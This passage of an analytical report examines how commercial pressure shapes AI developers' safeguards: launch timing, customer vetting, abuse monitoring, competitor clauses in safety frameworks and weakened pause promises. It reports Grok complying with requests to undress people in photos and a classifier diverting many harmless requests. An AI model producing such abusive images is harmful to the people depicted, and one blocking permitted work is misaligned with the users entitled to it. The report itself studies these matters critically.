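| Launching too early | OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Shown in that case; contradicted by delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 |
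| Dropping checks that put customers off | OpenAI's waitlist, 2021; Microsoft's application form, 2024 | Plausible: both companies dropped a check, but their reasons are uncertain |
| Promising privacy | OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms for businesses, 2026 | Shown |
| Going easy on large accounts | Microsoft's rule on who may change abuse monitoring | Plausible |
| Employing too few safety staff | xAI, 2026 | Plausible at xAI; contradicted at Anthropic |

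### Launching too early

When OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, it gave more weight to how much people liked and used the new version than to its expert testers' doubts. A commercial measure outweighed a safety concern, but this doesn't show that OpenAI was rushing to beat a rival.

The evidence on shortened testing is less direct. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews before launch would leave more problems for staged release and monitoring to catch, though they would not weaken those practices themselves.

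xAI, which owns the social network X, restricted an image tool only after mass abuse. In late December 2025, X users began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, mostly women and sometimes children, and Grok often complied. On 9 January 2026 xAI limited the tool on X to paying subscribers. Several days later, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, whoever asked. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation.

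Users needed no special trick to do this, so an initial release to a few thousand ordinary users would probably have revealed the problem. Limiting the tool to subscribers made abusers easier to trace, because they had to pay, but it also gave people who wanted such images a reason to subscribe. xAI plausibly had a commercial motive for the weak safeguards, because it had promoted Grok as less restricted than its rivals, but carelessness could also explain them.

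Other companies delayed models in 2026. OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to protect the weights better and improve the model's behaviour. It might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes a delay to the model's release.

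Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is evidence that investors don't punish every delay, but weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption might also have affected the price.

### Dropping checks that put customers off

Until November 2021, customers needed OpenAI's approval to use GPT-3. After OpenAI ended the waitlist, developers needed only to submit an email address to start, according to *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021). OpenAI justified the change on safety grounds, citing models that followed instructions better and a free content filter. It also expected to keep "streamlining the process for developers", so convenience was one of its aims.

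After OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3, it still reviewed applications built on the model before they went live and refused access from some countries, including Cuba, Iran and Russia, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021). But someone who wanted to misuse the API without launching a product would not have faced the application review. The company's next waitlist, for DALL·E 2, was hardly limiting access by the time it ended in September 2022, because more than 1.5 million people were already using the image generator.

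Microsoft's checks were stricter and lasted longer. When it made OpenAI's models generally available on its Azure cloud service in January 2023, applicants had to describe how they would use the models, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Launches Azure OpenAI* (2023). By March, they had to complete 25 items and give a company email address and website (Visual Studio Magazine, 2023). Microsoft explained that such early technology might behave unexpectedly. Under Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, only approved businesses and partners could use the models, and only for purposes they had declared.

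Microsoft relaxed these rules in steps. It first let customers add new purposes without reapplying (Microsoft, *Data and Privacy*). In July 2024, a customer asked how to register when the form had closed (shitrit, 2024, *Azure OpenAI registration forms are closed or not working*). By September, users were reporting that all Azure customers were eligible. Microsoft no longer requires a form for most models.

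Most Azure customers therefore no longer have to tell Microsoft what they plan to do with its models. Microsoft's current rules don't explain the change, but a commercial reason is plausible. Developers could already use OpenAI's models through its own API without a waitlist, so Microsoft's form probably drove away some customers while stopping few people determined to misuse a model. When two companies sell similar models and one has fewer checks, the other's checks lose it more business and prevent less misuse.

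Microsoft still requires customers to register before using some models. In December 2024 it required registration for o1, then a new OpenAI reasoning model, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*. Checking customers for the newest models and dropping the checks as models age is a form of staged release, but it is a safety measure only if the company has learned enough in the meantime to justify dropping them.

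### What business customers can obtain

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted limits on monitoring to suit business customers. OpenAI kept zero data retention for its frontier models, and Anthropic made exceptions to its new rule on storing business conversations after customers found the rule difficult. However, Anthropic's decision to introduce the rule shows that a developer will sometimes impose one that many of its customers dislike.

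Large customers may get more freedom than small ones. All Azure customers can adjust how strict the content filters are, but Microsoft considers requests to switch them off, or to change abuse monitoring, only from customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme. Account teams usually serve larger customers, so those who bring in the most revenue may also find it easiest to reduce monitoring. There is a safety argument for the restriction, because an account team should know its customers, but a large company can still have dishonest employees or have its API keys stolen.

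It would be more serious if developers ignored abuse by large customers. There is no public evidence that they do, but a developer would have little reason to publish such a case. Anthropic's totals for banned accounts don't separate large businesses from individuals, so they can't show whether the company treats the two groups alike.

### Safety staff

The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI in the months after the Grok image abuse. This suggests that xAI invested too little in safety, but the evidence is incomplete because xAI didn't answer the institute's survey.

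Anthropic, by contrast, is assigning more staff to safety work. Nolan reports that in recent months it moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. This has a commercial cost, because these employees could otherwise have worked on new products. Anthropic didn't say how many of them would work on misuse monitoring.

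### Clauses about competitors

Some developers' safety policies take competitors into account. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen companies and research groups with published frameworks compared their models' risks with those of other developers' models. The reasoning is that a company adds little risk by weakening its safeguards if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones.

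OpenAI included such a clause in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. It could lower the safeguards it requires after rigorously confirming that another developer had released a "High" or "Critical" model without comparable ones. But OpenAI set three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it.
- OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support this claim.

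The clause doesn't name particular safeguards, but the framework's examples include gradually widening access, identity checks, limits on fine-tuning, monitoring and bans, so OpenAI could use the clause to relax any of these. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) stresses the promise to remain more protective than the rival, but this means little if the rival has almost no safeguards.

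In ordinary release decisions too, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from competitors' models when it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI promises a specific announcement only if it lowers its requirements, so outsiders may not learn how much those models affected an ordinary launch.

The table sets OpenAI's clause beside similar passages in other companies' policies.

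| Developer and date of policy | What rivals' models could affect | Could this weaken the four practices? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards it requires | Yes, any of them |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The safeguards it requires | Yes, including monitoring |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether it promises to delay a model | Not directly |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Mainly how well it protects the weights | Only indirectly |
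| Meta, February 2025 | Whether it rates a model's risk as critical | Indirectly, through a lower rating |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | How dangerous it considers a model's abilities | Indirectly, through a lower rating |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Possibly how dangerous it considers a model's abilities | Indirectly, through a lower rating |

OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that a rival's unsafe release limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce the total risk. Williams and colleagues accept that this sounds reasonable, but argue that a company would struggle to establish any of the three facts it would need to know: that the rival's model is equally capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that weakening its own would add little risk. The second is especially hard to establish for monitoring and bans, because much of this work happens out of sight, and a company could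 easily conclude that a rival isn't monitoring its users when it is.

Even if a developer has perfect information about a rival's unguarded model, weakening its own safeguards could help attackers who don't know about that model or find it hard to use. Suppose the unguarded model could help 100 would-be attackers, but only 40 know this and the other 60 try a better-known model. The developer of the better-known model can still stop many of the 60. If it drops its safeguards, up to 60 more people get help. Some serious offenders kept using Claude and ChatGPT when open-weight models were available, which supports this argument. Attackers may also gain from combining two models with different strengths.

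Williams and colleagues also warn that several companies could each make a small reduction that seemed harmless while the total risk kept growing. This is plausible but has not been shown. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its clause, and there is no public evidence that it has used the clause. When Astra reached the Critical level, OpenAI added safeguards.

### Weakened promises to pause

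The changes that drew the most criticism in 2026 were to promises to stop or delay work on a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Its reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates with strong concerns about advanced AI. Those concerns may have affected their grades, but anyone can check the changes by comparing the old and new policies.

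Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But a separate clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with narrower ones. In the July edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead over its competitors and lacks a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The other is when every competitor with a highly capable model has such an argument and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause but doesn't promise one.

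Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests could not clearly establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but every developer can use it to justify continuing.

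The new policy is firmer about access and monitoring than about pausing. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep certain protections whatever its rivals do. These include classifiers, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, and threat intelligence to find new jailbreaks. The appendix on competitors covers delays and the overall reduction of risk, but does not mention any of the four practices by name.

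Anthropic's promises on monitoring depend less on its rivals than they did in 2025, but its promise to pause depends on them more. The weaker promise to pause could still affect staged release, because a company that no longer has to postpone a dangerous model can give it to its first users earlier. Anthropic may still choose to wait, as it did in November, but outsiders can't rely on that as much as on a promise.

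### When stricter checks are good for business

Companies also have commercial reasons to check their customers and ban some of them. Distillation helps rivals, fraud costs money, and selling to some countries can break export rules. Williams and colleagues add that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that a company may face greater legal liability if it recognises a danger and later weakens its safeguards.

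Developers can also sell restricted access. Individuals need a paid plan to apply for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, and Google planned to offer Gemini 4 Argon to paying customers straight after offering it to selected defenders. Anthropic offered Glasswing's participants free usage, so it wasn't simply selling access, though some of them could become valuable customers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepts that commercial competition creates a "very real" race to the bottom but argues that companies can also compete to be safer. He asks new employees who joined because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he reports, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account. The effect should be strongest for practices that people can see, because a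 job applicant can read a published policy but can't easily tell how much misuse a company's monitoring misses.

These incentives could lead companies to be strict about checks that protect their revenue but lax about those that protect the public. Companies' behavior so far only partly fits this prediction.

| Practice | Whom it mainly protects | What happened | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on OpenAI's API customers | OpenAI, from copying and fraud | Required for some products | Yes |
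| Identity checks on ChatGPT users | The public | Only occasional | Yes |
| OpenAI's reports of violent users in 2025 | The public | Only for credible and imminent plans | Yes |
| Vetting for OpenAI's cybersecurity models | The public and other companies | OpenAI's strictest customer checks | No |
| Claude Fable 5's classifiers | The public | Diverted even many harmless requests | No |
| Anthropic's checks against distillation | Anthropic | Thousands of fraudulent accounts got through | No |

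Any of these checks can serve more than one purpose, so the table can't prove why developers adopted them. But a preference for revenue alone doesn't explain why OpenAI demands so much from security researchers, or why Anthropic accepted so many false alarms. Developers may be strictest where one failure could cause a public disaster traceable to their model. A cyberattack on a hospital fits that description better than violence by one user among hundreds of millions.

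### What lawsuits, regulators and governments add

Outside pressure can make weak checks worse for a developer than strong ones. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian ministers asked OpenAI to set up a direct line to the police, and the company promised to do so. xAI tightened Grok's image restrictions while regulators in several countries were taking action. The timing suggests that governments influenced both decisions, although public anger was growing too.

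Lawsuits have a less certain effect. If the families suing OpenAI over the shooting won, developers would have a strong financial reason to act on serious alerts. But OpenAI faces these lawsuits partly because it had found and reviewed the account, so a badly designed rule could reward companies that don't monitor for misuse. Courts could avoid this by considering both whether a company's monitoring was reasonable and how it responded to alerts.

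The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September, after the two companies had come under scrutiny for security incidents they had not previously disclosed. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported on 15 October that the agency had demanded documents from both. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the subpoenas covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

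The agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include promising monitoring that a company doesn't carry out. This could lead companies to keep their promises or make fewer of them. The agency's interest in privacy could also discourage them from storing more conversations. The inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing, and no public evidence yet shows that it has changed any of the four practices.

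Government requests have had a more immediate effect, as with the restricted release of GPT-5.6 Sol. But a request to one company can leave its rivals free to take its customers. The June directive took Anthropic's strongest models offline while other developers kept selling theirs.

Laws that apply to every developer avoid this problem, but they leave a gap if they mainly enforce companies' own policies. OpenAI has published a separate document on how it meets California's SB 53 and the EU Code, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. If California accused a company under SB 53 of breaking its own framework, the company could argue that a competitor clause in the framework allowed it to lower its safeguards. A law that set minimum customer checks and monitoring for the most dangerous closed models would close this gap, and companies that already do this work would no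 longer lose customers to those that don't.
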